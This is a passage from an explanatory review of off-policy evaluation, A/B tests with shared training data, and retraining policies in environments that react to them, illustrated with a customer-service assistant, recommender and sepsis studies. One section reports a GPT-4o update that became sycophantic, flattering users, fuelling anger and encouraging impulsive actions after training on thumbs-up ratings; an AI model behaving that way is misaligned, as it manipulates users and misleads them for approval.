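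Leaving out the five most exposed coats worked much better, with 75% of pairs in the right order. But this approach didn't help in every case. On the Yahoo data, leaving out the popular songs lowered τ from 0.599 to 0.407 when the score counted only the top five songs on each user's list. Importance weighting gave weak results, but the researchers had to guess the propensities from each item's popularity, and it might do better in a system that recorded them.

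Standard tests can do even worse than this. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, compared rankings from ordinary logs with rankings based on much fuller feedback. For MovieLens, where 51 users had judged a large pool of suggested films, the best agreement was a τ of 0.43. For KuaiRec, a short-video dataset in which 1,411 users had been shown nearly all of 3,327 videos, τ was negative under every test design, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59. At −0.59, only about 20% of pairs were in the right order.

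Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They treated the fraction of a video that someone watched as a rating, which may have hurt some models, and the KuaiRec data did not preserve the order of events. Their tests also did not correct for how the log was produced, so they show the danger of ignoring propensities rather than a failure of off-policy evaluation.

### Catalogues too large to cover

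Accurate propensities help little when most of them are tiny. Betlei (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Semantic ID Recommenders*, reports that production logs from a large online shopping recommender had an effective sample size of about 0.3% of the number of records, so a million logged recommendations were about as informative as 3,000 from the policy being evaluated.

Betlei's remedy is to weight groups of similar items instead of single items. Suppose the old policy shows a certain camera in 0.1% of cases and the new one in 5%. A sale of that camera would normally get a weight of 50. With grouping, if the old policy shows cameras of any kind in 4% of cases and the new one in 8%, every camera sale gets a weight of 2. Grouping introduces bias if the two policies show different mixes of cameras and some cameras sell better than others.

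In a simulation with 7,339 videos and 5,000 records, grouping reduced the typical error from 0.155 to 0.087, when the true value was 0.499. But Betlei used the true values to choose the group size, and a rule that used only the log had an error of 0.109. Better estimates also hardly improved the choice between policies. When Betlei ranked 16 variants of a recommender, grouping raised the rank correlation τ only from 0.15 to 0.18. At 0.18, about 59% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

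Betlei assumes that both policies choose from the same items. Many recommenders first use a *candidate generator* to cut the catalogue to a shortlist, then rank the items on it. A new generator can put items on the shortlist that the old one left out. Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, points out that this changes both the policy's value and the amount of evidence available for estimating it. The proposed score is

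estimated value − λ × mean squared importance weight,

where λ sets the penalty for weak evidence. Suppose one recommender has an estimated value of 0.60 and a mean squared weight of 40, while another has 0.58 and 5. With λ = 0.001, their scores are 0.560 and 0.575, so the team would choose the second. If the estimates are accurate, this caution can cost at most λ times the best policy's mean squared weight, or 0.04 here.

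Chapagain tested the method in simulations and on reconstructed MovieLens data, and does not claim that it always finds the highest-value policy. The method also has no data on items that the old generator never offered.

### When an offline estimate beats an A/B test

Companies often use offline estimates to screen algorithms and an A/B test to make the final choice, because the offline estimates are noisier. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) shows that the noisier estimates can still lead to better choices. In 10,000 trials with two fairly similar video recommenders, A and B, comparing the average results of an A/B test picked the worse recommender 27.49% of the time, while importance weighting using only A's log did so 9.05% of the time.

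The offline method has an advantage because both of its estimates come from the same records. If the log happens to contain unusually enthusiastic viewers, both estimates are too high and much of the error cancels out. An A/B test gives each recommender different viewers, so their errors are independent. The variance of the difference between two estimates is

variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance.

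For example, suppose each A/B average has a standard error of 2 points. The difference then has a standard error of 2.8. If each offline estimate has a standard error of 4 points but the two estimates have a correlation of 0.95, their difference has a standard error of 1.3. If B is two points better, A would still score higher about 24% of the time in the A/B test and about 6% of the time in the offline comparison.

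But Konishi and colleagues built their A/B test from logged data, and a given video had the same expected reward whichever recommender showed it. Users could not react to the choice of recommender, so M(b) and M(q) were identical and the only errors came from sampling. If the customer-service assistant's users do react, a precise offline comparison would make us more confident in the worse policy. A live test could reveal at least part of the drop to 45%, although live tests also have errors.

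Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar limitation in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*. They ranked learning algorithms using simulated A/B data, then ran them in a simulator with the same reward probabilities, which they describe as a best case. Their offline estimate also treats each algorithm as a fixed rule, although the algorithm keeps learning once it is running.

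### When other players adapt

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the environment does react, using games in which the other players adapt to a new policy. In Leduc, a simplified form of poker, they looked at updates that seemed to improve the player when the opponents' responses were ignored. Of these updates, 2.5% had made the player worse after the opponents adapted for one step, and 51.7% had done so after eight steps.

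They also studied 90 decisions about which update to adopt, 30 each in Leduc, Kuhn (an even simpler poker game), and a multi-player game from the Melting Pot collection. In 51 of them, none of the options that looked best beforehand was among the best after deployment. All of this was simulation, and such reversals may be rarer in customer service, because customers usually want the assistant to succeed, while a poker opponent gains from the player's mistakes.

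Wang and colleagues also prove that a method can rank policies almost perfectly overall and still get every decision wrong. Suppose 100 policies have values evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the method's only mistake is swapping two neighbours. Its average error is 0.0002 and its rank correlation is above 0.9999. But if every proposed update replaces the better of those two policies with the worse one, the method will approve every update. A good average result on a benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that the method will judge a particular update correctly.

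### Treatment policies learned from intensive-care records

The medical evidence mostly concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a 2019 critique of treatment policies trained with Q-learning. Among the sickest patients, common treatments have consistently low rewards, while a rare treatment may get a high estimated value from very little data.

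For example, suppose 40% of these patients survive under any treatment, and doctors gave each of ten rare treatments to only five patients. There is about a 60% chance that at least four of the five patients survived on at least one of these treatments, which would make that treatment look at least twice as good as it is.

Confounding is harder to detect. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, trained two policies on a public database of intensive-care records. Fitted Q evaluation gave them similar values, 65.29 and 63.43. They then changed only the patients' lactate levels in the data and looked at how much treatment each policy recommended. High lactate can be a sign of shock, and guidelines call for more treatment as it rises. The lower-scoring policy increased treatment by about 10%, while the higher-scoring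 one cut it by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels and partly reversed the cut only at extreme ones.

They attribute this to doctors withdrawing drugs when dying patients move to comfort care. These patients often have high lactate, but the records don't show that the goal of treatment has changed, so the policy learned to withdraw treatment from patients in shock. This is plausible, but Ren and Liao could not confirm it because they could not identify the comfort-care patients. Changing one measurement at a time may also create combinations that no real patient would have, and following a guideline doesn't prove that a policy would save lives. Still, the test exposed a dangerous pattern that the value estimate did not reveal.

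Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, examine OVISS, a 2025 study that used records of more than 14,000 patients to learn when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in septic shock. Off-policy evaluation projected an odds ratio for death of 0.81 compared with the doctors' decisions. If 40% of patients would die under the doctors' decisions, about 35% would die under the learned policy, a relative reduction of 12%. Randomised trials of this class of drugs found a relative reduction of 5%, with a confidence interval from 13% fewer deaths to 4% more.

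The trials don't refute the projection, because they tested whether to give the drugs, and choosing the right time for each patient might help more. But Murray and colleagues note that OVISS lacked data on important influences such as antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. They estimate that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole benefit if it had an association of at least 46% with both vasopressin use and death. The reward is also a concern, because the policy lost 20 points for a death and gained one each time the dose of another drug fell, which means 20 such reductions could offset a death.

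OVISS did not report any prospective use of the policy. Murray and colleagues compare studies that put a policy into practice to phase 3 drug trials, and consider off-policy evaluation suitable only for generating hypotheses. A prospective study would also show how doctors respond to the policy's advice, which old records cannot show.

### Estimating a value in an environment that reacts

To estimate q's value in M(q) before deployment, a team has to assume something about the reaction. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) proves that for some kinds of reaction, data from before deployment are enough to learn a good classifier. In one such case, deployment shifts the label probabilities according to a linear rule.

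A linear assumption would also help the customer-service team. Suppose the success rate of asking falls steadily from 60% when the assistant asks first in 10% of cases to 45% when it asks in 80%. If x is the share of cases in which it asks first, the overall success rate is about

0.5 + 0.121x − 0.214x².

The assistant would solve the most cases, 51.7%, at x = 0.28. Asking somewhat more often than the old policy did would therefore help slightly, but raising the rate to 80% would do harm. The slope of this line can't be estimated from b's log, because the log covers only one value of x.

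The team could estimate the slope by deploying small variations. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) describes methods that perturb the deployed model to see how the data change. If the assistant asked first in 5% of cases in some regions and 15% in others, the success rate of asking would differ by about 2.1 points. The team would need about 110,000 cases for that difference to be twice its standard error. With rates of 10% and 30%, about 14,000 would be enough. Larger changes are easier to measure but expose more customers to a policy that may be worse.

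The variations have to run long enough for customers to form new habits, and they should run at the same time. *Partially Performative Prediction* considers environments that change partly for reasons unrelated to the model. If the team tried one rate in November and another in December, it could mistake the effect of the holidays for a reaction to the questions. The slope might also differ at 80%, so a straight line fitted to low rates could still give the wrong answer.

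Confidence intervals need similar information. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) derive the uncertainty for models that an organisation retrains and redeploys a fixed number of times. This uncertainty includes the sampling error in the latest data and the error carried over from earlier deployments, which affected those data. Their estimates of it also rely on perturbing the policy.

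A team that can test only a few of its candidates can use past releases to correct its offline estimates. Suppose that live gains have fallen short of those estimates by an average of 4 points, with a standard deviation of 6 points. A candidate with an estimated gain of 7 points then has an expected gain of 3 and about a 31% chance of a loss. Wang and colleagues use a correction like this to test next the candidate whose result should most improve the final decision for its cost. Each result also updates the predictions for similar candidates.

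In a driving simulator with eight candidates and four tests, the chosen candidate fell short of the best one by an average of 0.0055, compared with 0.0435 with randomly allocated tests. Part of that gain may come from the correction, which the random method didn't use. In an earlier experiment with only one test, the method did worse than random testing (0.072 against 0.049). The method also depends on each test showing the full reaction, which a short trial on a few users may not do.

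### How rarely anyone has checked

None of the recommender or intensive-care studies above compares an off-policy estimate with the same policy's value after full deployment. They used random ratings, fuller feedback, simulations or A/B tests rebuilt from logs, or made no live comparison. One reason is that most academics cannot run experiments on a live platform (*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, 2026).

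The closest evidence comes from the tutoring study and Meta's chatbots, where researchers compared predictions with results from real people. In both cases the predictions were informative but did not reliably identify the better policy. Meta's predictions came from reward models rather than importance weighting, and the outcomes came from live tests, which could miss reactions that develop only after everyone has the new version.

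Full deployment also makes the comparison harder because nobody is left on the old policy. If the assistant's success rate fell from 51% to 46% after the release, the questions might have caused the drop, or a faulty product might have brought in harder cases. Keeping 5% of customers on the old policy would help separate these explanations, since harder cases would lower the success rate in both groups. But those customers might have heard that the assistant always asks questions and changed how they write to it.

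## Testing policies live when they share training data

An A/B test randomly assigns customers to the old or new policy and compares the results. It needs no propensities or reward model, because it measures each policy's rewards directly on real customers. It can also capture some of the customers' reaction to the new policy. With 1,000 customers in each group, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

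The comparison assumes that one customer's result doesn't depend on which policy other customers get. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) describes a farming trial in which rain washes fertiliser from a treated plot onto an untreated one, so both benefit. Similarly, if two versions of the assistant retrain every night on one shared log, each learns from the other's customers. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting error *symbiosis bias*.

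Jeunen argues that most companies pool their data this way because a single log is simple to run and splitting it leaves each model with less training data. Freezing the models during the test may not be enough, since they may still use shared inputs that keep changing, such as learned descriptions of users and items.

### What the test should measure

After the test, the company will run one algorithm for everyone, where "algorithm" includes the retraining as well as the current policy. The quantity it needs is the *total treatment effect*:

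average result with everyone on the new algorithm − average result with everyone on the old one,

where each algorithm trains only on the data it would then produce. Neither average is observable while both algorithms are running.

In Brennan and colleagues' model, the expected result for one user is

β + δM + Σ wγ.

Here β is the algorithm's basic performance, M is the number of items it can recommend and δ is the value of each item. The sum runs over users. The weight w is how much another user's data helps the algorithm serve this user, and γ is the value of that data, which can depend on which algorithm serves each of the two users.

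Suppose the old assistant would solve 50% of cases before learning from any new data. The new one would solve 49% because some of its extra questions waste time, but those questions also produce better training data. Training on a log produced entirely by the old assistant raises either assistant's success rate by 2 points, and training on one produced entirely by the new assistant raises it by 6. The success rate would therefore reach 52% if everyone used the old assistant and 55% if everyone used the new one, so the total treatment effect is +3 points.

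A test that splits customers equally and pools the data goes as follows:

1. The new assistant asks its extra questions and loses a point.
2. Each algorithm supplies half of the shared log, which is therefore worth 4 points to both.
3. The old algorithm gains 4 points instead of 2, because it learns from answers to questions it never asked. It reaches 54%.
4. The new algorithm gains 4 points instead of 6, because half of its training data came from the old one. It reaches 53%.

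The new algorithm looks one point worse, although releasing it would gain three. Adding more customers would only make the wrong answer more precise.

### Evidence that shared data matters

Jeunen simulated five algorithms that each chose among 11 items with click rates between 5% and 15%. With pooled data, algorithms that always or nearly always chose the item with the best record did very well. With separate data, Thompson sampling, which also tries items that could plausibly be the best, performed best, and an algorithm that sometimes chose at random rose from last place to second. The simulation ran for two million rounds with identical users, so it shows that rankings can reverse but not how often they do.

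Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users and 1,000 items, with ten new items arriving in each of 100 periods. They compared four recommenders in pairs: one that knew users' tastes, one that chose at random, and two that learned from past choices. In the worst cases, pooling the data made users appear to take up recommendations at nearly ten times the true rate. The bias was often one-sided, with one algorithm benefiting much more than the other from its competitor's data.

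They also analysed a live test on a recommender with millions of users. The company randomised whole countries, and in 25% of them the new algorithm boosted recently published content. If the training data leaked, the old algorithm should also have started recommending more recent content, especially in countries whose users had similar tastes to those in the boosted countries. Consistent with this, engagement with recent content in countries on the old algorithm rose more where users had previously engaged with the same content as users in boosted countries. The boosted countries showed almost no such relationship.

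This is good evidence of a leak, but Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous. Countries with similar tastes may also follow the same trends or share links with each other. The company didn't compare the test's estimate with the effect of a full release, so the size of the bias is unknown. The results suggest that clustering users by country can help, but they don't show how much.

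### Separating the data

Three designs reduce the leak, but each has a drawback. In a *data-diverted* test, each algorithm trains only on its own users' data. A *cluster-randomised* test assigns each group of similar users to one algorithm. A *user-corpus co-diverted* test splits the items as well as the users, so each user sees only items from their own half. For the assistant, the items might be help articles.

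The table applies Brennan and colleagues' formulas to the example, where the true effect is +3. It assumes that a quarter of what an algorithm learns about a customer comes from other clusters, and that the full set of articles adds 4 points for the old algorithm and 6 for the new one.

| Design | What it removes | What it adds | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | Nothing | Nothing | −1 |
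| Data-diverted | Learning from the other algorithm's cases | Each algorithm has half the data | +1 |
| Cluster-randomised | Sharing within a cluster | A less precise estimate | +2 |
| Co-diverted | Sharing through cases and items | Half the data and half the items | 0 |

Separating the data can produce a larger error than pooling it if the groups are unequal in size. If only 10% of customers get the new algorithm, it gains 0.6 points from its own log while the old one gains 1.8, and the new algorithm looks 2.2 points worse. The company can instead give the old algorithm a separate comparison group of 10% and leave the other 80% out of the analysis, which reduces the apparent loss to 0.6 points. These figures assume that the benefit of data is proportional to its amount. In practice the first cases usually add the most benefit, so a small log would be less of a disadvantage.

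Clustering works well only if little learning crosses between clusters. In this model, if the data are equally useful to both algorithms, clustering is less biased than data diversion when less than half of the learning crosses. Clustering also makes the results less precise. By Brennan and colleagues' rough estimate, the error grows with the square root of the number of users per cluster, so clusters of 100 would make it ten times as large. The increase is smaller if users in the same cluster behave quite differently. In the simulation setting they highlight, co-diversion reduced the bias most and clustering least, but the order depended on the algorithms and on how clearly users' tastes fell into groups.

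### Weighted training

Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, lets both algorithms use the whole log but gives each case a different weight for each algorithm. A classifier estimates the probability g that a case with given features came from the new algorithm's group. If that group contains a share s of the users, the weights are

g/s for training the new algorithm, and (1 − g)/(1 − s) for training the old one.

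Suppose a test assigns 500 customers to an old assistant that asks a question first 10% of the time and 500 to a new one that does so 80% of the time. The log will contain 450 questions, 400 of them from the new assistant, so g is 0.89 for a question. Each question gets a weight of 1.78 when training the new assistant and 0.22 when training the old one. After weighting, 80% of the new assistant's training data are questions, as they would be after a full release. The effective sample size is 669, compared with 500 if each assistant used only its own cases.

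Si compared the methods in a simulated video service with 1.28 million users per test, repeating each test 100 times. The results below are for the effect on the share of short videos. To count false alarms, Si also ran tests in which both groups used the same algorithm.

| Training during the test | Average error (points) | Spread between tests (points) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
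| Models frozen | 1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weighted data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Separating or weighting the data nearly removes the bias, but it makes the standard significance test useless for this outcome because the test raises false alarms more often than the intended 5% of the time. This is probably because everyone in a group gets the same trained model. If that model drifts, all the group's results move together, but the test treats users as independent. A team could check for this by training several copies of the same algorithm on separate groups and measuring how much their results differ. For the other two outcomes, weighted training had false alarm rates of 9% and 11%.

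A simpler alternative is to discard the cases where the two algorithms disagree most. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BAFF* with models that choose adverts and bid for advertising space. They first gave one model all the traffic for two days to get a reference model trained without the other's data. They then ran both models for two days and trained new versions on that log, using different rules for sharing data.

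In the final three-day test, the reference model's cost per click was 19.58 in local currency. The cost was 9.73 for the version trained on pooled data and 10.74 for the one trained only on its own data. It was 20.02 for a version that dropped cases where the other model had bid more, and 24.94 for one with looser limits on both bids and choice of advert. The test measured the effect of sharing data unusually directly, but it covered one advertiser and the 95% intervals were wide, running from 10.78 to 131.49 for the version with looser limits.

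### More precision, but not less bias

Propensities can make a live test more precise. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, points out that when two policies would take the same action, the outcome adds noise but no information about which policy is better. Giving such cases less weight would roughly halve the variance in the assistant's test, as would doubling the number of customers. Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026), in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, propose a related method that falls back to the ordinary comparison when the policies have nothing in common.

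Both methods assume that users don't affect one another, so they don't remove symbiosis bias. Jeunen's 2026 method also assumes that an action works equally well in both groups. In the earlier example of customers who tire of questions, the new assistant is 5 points worse. The reweighted estimate would show a loss of only 2.3 points because it mixes the two groups' results for asking.

### When a shared-data test still picks the right algorithm

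A company may not need the exact size of the effect if the test identifies the better algorithm. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows that whether it does depends on why the other algorithm is worse. An algorithm that explores too much wastes choices whether or not it shares data, so the test still picks the right one. But an algorithm that explores too little can benefit from data the other gathers by exploring, and the test may then pick the wrong one.

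Their main example is a greedy algorithm, which tries each action once and then always takes the one with the best average so far. In their simulations, one action succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. There is a 4% chance that the better action fails on its first try and the worse one succeeds. If greedy ran alone, it would then never try the better action again, and its losses would keep growing. With a shared log, the exploring algorithm keeps trying the better action, so greedy soon returns to it. Li and colleagues prove that greedy's total expected loss then stays below a fixed limit, however long the test runs, while the exploring algorithm's loss keeps growing. Greedy therefore scores better in the test, but it would do much worse if the company released it to everyone.

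Sharing training data could also mislead a team comparing a highly pessimistic policy with one that makes some choices at random. The pessimistic policy would learn from the random choices without giving up any reward to make them. If the team then released it in place of the other policy, the random choices would stop, and it would lose that source of data.

Li and colleagues suggest watching the overall average as the company shifts traffic between the algorithms. Giving more traffic to the apparent winner should raise the average, so a fall is a sign that the comparison may be misleading. In the earlier example with pooled data, the old algorithm looks one percentage point better at any split. But the overall success rate rises from 52.3% when 10% of customers have the new algorithm to 53.5% when 50% do, so moving traffic away from the apparent winner helps.

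The warning is easy to miss because the stages run at different times, and a change in the mix of cases could hide a rise of 1.2 points. The proofs also cover only repeated choices among a few actions whose success rates are fixed and don't depend on the situation. They concern the expected difference, so a single test can still pick the wrong algorithm by chance.

### Effects that need time or a wide release

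Even with separate data, a small test runs in an environment that the old policy mostly shaped. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes examples from the gaming platform Roblox. A new thumbnail format showed no significant benefit in tests before either of two launches, but later analyses found a gain both times, possibly because creators redesigned their thumbnails only after the release. Changes to the ranking algorithm also had small benefits in tests and larger ones after launch. The paper gives no figures and does not establish the causes, so these cases show that the problem is plausible but not how common it is.

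Exploration is especially hard to test on a small scale. If 5% of users explore a whole catalogue, they barely change which items become known, and users outside the test share whatever they discover. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a co-diverted test, which paired a percentage of the users with the same percentage of the videos on a short-video platform with billions of users. The new system reserved some slots for new or little-known videos. Once a video had enough positive reactions, it had to compete normally. Over three months, about 50% more videos went on to receive at least 10,000 positive reactions than under the old system. Ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show no change in engagement, or a loss.

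Small tests can also miss harm that is delayed or rare. In Facebook's clickbait experiment, users' activity rose at first but had fallen two years later. A fault that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of never appearing in a test of 10,000 conversations, but would affect about 1,000 of the first ten million after release.

### The ChatGPT update that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that the company began releasing on 24 April 2025. The updated model's responses were *sycophantic*, or too focused on pleasing users. They flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

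The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and the release process did not specifically test for it. The company gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

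OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have combined to contribute to the sycophancy. It believes they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had also seen memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

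The A/B tests measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups is likely to do well on tests that count them, so the tests were not an independent check on the new reward. OpenAI blames missing measurements rather than the tests' size or length, and longer tests with the same measurements might have given the same result. The problem became clear within days of the wide release, when it had already reached everyone.

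### A sequence for release

For the customer-service assistant, a careful release could have four stages:

1. Use the offline estimate to reject weak candidates and decide what the live test must be able to detect. The estimated gain is 7 points, but the team should also be able to detect a loss of 2.
2. Test the old and new algorithms on two random groups of equal size, each with its own training data, and leave everyone else out of the comparison. With about 10,000 customers per group, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, or less if the models drift as they did in Si's simulation. The team should read some of the conversations and measure something that training does not reward, such as whether promised refunds arrived.
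3. Expand in stages, perhaps to 10%, 50% and then 95% of customers. Zheng and Zhao recommend including a 50–50 stage to see whether the effect grows with wider use. Each stage should last long enough for customers to form habits and for delayed outcomes to arrive.
4. Keep the last 5% on the old version for several months as a *long-term holdout*, to reveal slow effects.

Symbiosis bias can also affect the holdout. In the earlier example, if the old algorithm keeps retraining on the pooled log, it will solve 55.8% of the holdout's cases, compared with 54.8% for everyone else. The release would look like a mistake even though it raised the overall success rate from 52% to about 55%. Freezing the old policy at 52% would give a much better estimate of the gain, 2.8 points. But a frozen policy becomes outdated as products and customers change, so the new version will look better each month even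 if it isn't improving.

The team should agree on the conditions for a rollback before the first stage. It might restore the old version if the success rate falls 2 points below the comparison group's, or after a single serious error such as a refund to the wrong account. If it checks the results every day, it needs always-valid intervals, or chance alone will eventually trigger a rollback. Human concerns should count as well. OpenAI has committed to blocking launches over poor behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.

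A rollback is quick only if the old model, prompt and settings are still ready to run. The withdrawn version's conversations stay in the log after a rollback, so the team needs to label them by policy version. Otherwise the next model may learn from the same thumbs-ups that caused the problem.

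## Retraining on data from the policy's own deployment

After each release, the team trains the next policy on the log from that deployment. If customers react to each release, every retrained policy can look like an improvement when evaluated on the latest log while the service gets worse.

### Stable and optimal policies

Mandal and colleagues define two kinds of policy that a team might aim for. A policy p is *performatively stable* if no other policy would earn more reward in M(p), the environment that p creates. It is *performatively optimal* if no other policy p′ would earn more reward in M(p′) than p earns in M(p). Retraining leaves a stable policy unchanged because no other policy would do better in the environment that produced its log.

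In the earlier example of customers who tire of the assistant's questions, answering at once solves 50% of cases. If q is the share of cases in which the assistant asks first, asking solves

0.621 − 0.214q.

The stable share is 0.57. Both openings then solve 50% of cases, so no change would help in that environment. The optimal share is the 0.28 found earlier, which solves 51.7%. At that share asking still solves 56% of cases, so the log favours asking more often. But each extra question makes customers less patient with all the others. The slope of the overall success rate contains both effects:

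(0.121 − 0.214q) − 0.214q.

The part in brackets is the advantage of asking over answering, which the team can estimate from the log. The last term is the harm to the questions the assistant already asks, which the team can't estimate from one policy's log. At q = 0.28 both are about 0.06, so they cancel.

The best policy may use an action that never looks better than the alternative in the logs. Mandal and colleagues give an example with two actions, a and b, whose rewards are 0.5 − εθ and 0.5 + εθ, where θ is how often the policy chooses a, as a fraction, and ε is a small positive number. Always choosing b is stable and earns 0.5. Setting θ to 0.25 earns ε/8 more on average, because choosing a raises the reward for b.

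### How retraining moves the policy

The simplest approach is to switch completely to whichever opening did better in the latest environment. A more gradual approach is to change q after each cycle by the difference between the two success rates. In the table, both approaches start from the old policy, and we assume that customers adjust fully before each retraining.

| Cycle | Full retraining: share asked, success rate | Small steps: share asked, success rate |
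|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10, 51.0% | 0.10, 51.0% |
| 1 | 1.00, 40.7% | 0.20, 51.6% |
| 2 | 0.00, 50.0% | 0.28, 51.7% |
| 3 | 1.00, 40.7% | 0.34, 51.6% |
| 7 | 1.00, 40.7% | 0.48, 50.9% |
| Long run | Alternates, averaging 45.4% | 0.57, 50.0% |

Full retraining swings the assistant between always asking a question and always answering at once, but only if the team knows the success rates of both each time it retrains. In practice, the log from q = 0 contains no questions, so the team can't estimate from it how well asking works, and the assistant would probably keep answering at once.

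Small steps avoid the swing, but they pass the best policy after two cycles and continue in the same direction. By the seventh cycle, the assistant does worse than it did before the team began retraining. With enough data, every step would pass off-policy evaluation, because asking does better than answering in each log.

Retraining would work well if customers reacted much less. For example, if the success rate of asking were 0.621 − 0.05q, always asking would be both stable and optimal, and full retraining would reach that policy in one cycle.

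### Penalties that make retraining settle

Mandal and colleagues stop the swing by adding a penalty. They describe a policy by its *occupancy*, the discounted number of times it would take each action in each state. Each retraining maximises

total reward − (λ/2) × the sum of the squared occupancies,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring makes it costly to concentrate on a few actions, so the policy spreads its choices.

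For the assistant, this gives a simple rule. If A is the latest success rate of asking, the next share is

0.5 + (A − 0.5)/(2λ),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. With λ = 0.2, the share goes from 0.10 to 0.75, 0.40, 0.59 and 0.49, and settles at 0.52. With λ = 0.05 it swings between 0 and 1 as before. The dividing line is λ = 0.107, above which each change in the share causes a smaller change in the next one. At 0.52 the assistant solves 50.5% of cases, which is still less than the old policy's 51.0%.

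The general theorem needs a *sensitivity* condition. When the occupancies change by some amount, the rewards may change by at most ε_r times that amount and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p times it. With S states, retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised problem if

λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

For the assistant's single decision, the formula requires λ above 3.6, about 34 times the value it needs. At that strength, the assistant would ask in 50.2% of cases because the penalty would almost entirely determine its choice. A discount factor of 0.9 would multiply the threshold by 10,000. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what makes retraining unstable (strong reactions and long horizons) than for choosing λ. Mandal and colleagues also prove that the policy reached by retraining gets closer to the optimal one as the environment becomes less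 sensitive.

When the log is finite, each retraining also needs data with coverage in the environment as it is at that point. Pessimistic training makes this harder because it tends to narrow coverage from one cycle to the next.

"Performative Reinforcement Learning" tests retraining on a small grid where one agent steers towards a goal and simulated partners can override its moves for a penalty. When the partners responded very abruptly to a new policy, retraining did not converge. When they responded more smoothly, it converged only if the regularization strength λ was large enough. Updating the policy in steps also converged if the steps were small enough.

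### Customers who adjust slowly

Rank and colleagues let the environment adjust only partway to the new policy after each release. Suppose customers close half the remaining gap every week. If the assistant goes from asking in 10% of cases to always asking, the success rate of asking falls from 60% to 50.3% after one week and 45.5% after two, eventually approaching 40.7%. A team that retrained after the first week would conclude that asking was still slightly better than answering.

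One remedy is to keep each policy for several rounds and train only on data from the last one. In this example, keeping a policy for seven weeks would leave less than 1% of the gap, but the data from the first six would go unused. Rank and colleagues' *mixed delayed* method also uses the earlier rounds, taking v times as many records from each round as from the one before. With three rounds and v = 1.1, the rounds supply 30%, 33% and 37% of the training data. In theory, this saves the most data when the environment depends heavily on its own past, because older records then remain nearly correct.

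In 20 runs on a similar grid, the mixed method settled faster than either retraining every round or training only on the last round. Rank and colleagues measured each policy's distance from the policies at the end of the same run, so the comparison covers speed, not reward.

### Aiming for the optimal policy

All these methods are designed to find a stable policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* gives a method designed to find the optimal policy. It deploys pairs of slightly different policies, measures each in the environment it creates, and moves towards the better one. In the earlier example, the assistant would solve 50.6% of cases overall with the 5% variation and 51.3% with the 15% variation, so the team should ask more. Around q = 0.28, the two policies in a pair would do equally well, and the team would stop.

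This method accounts for the harm that ordinary retraining misses, but it needs a lot of data. The team would need about 65,000 cases for the difference between 5% and 15% to be twice its standard error. The method also has to try many possible changes to the policy when there are many states and actions. In the paper's simulation, with only five states and four actions, it used 1,000 pairs of policies in each of 401 rounds, or about 800,000 policy evaluations. Halving the permitted error requires roughly 16 times as many evaluations.

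The proof assumes that the environment changes smoothly with the policy, that every policy visits every state often enough, and that a penalty favouring random choices is strong compared with the environment's reaction to the policy. If the penalty is too weak, the guarantee allows an extra error that grows as the environment reacts more strongly.

The simulated environment rewarded each action by the probability with which the policy chose it, much as people get more from a service whose behaviour they can predict. Ordinary retraining started from equal probabilities and never changed the policy, because every action earned the same 0.25. A policy that always chose the same action in each state would have earned 1 per step. The new method improved steadily, but the comparison put ordinary retraining at a disadvantage by starting it at a stable point.

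### When no single policy is stable

Sometimes the reaction is abrupt. Suppose asking solves 60% of cases when the assistant asks in fewer than half of them, and 40% otherwise. Then no share of asking is stable, because always asking looks best in the log when the share is below one half, and never asking looks best when it is one half or more.

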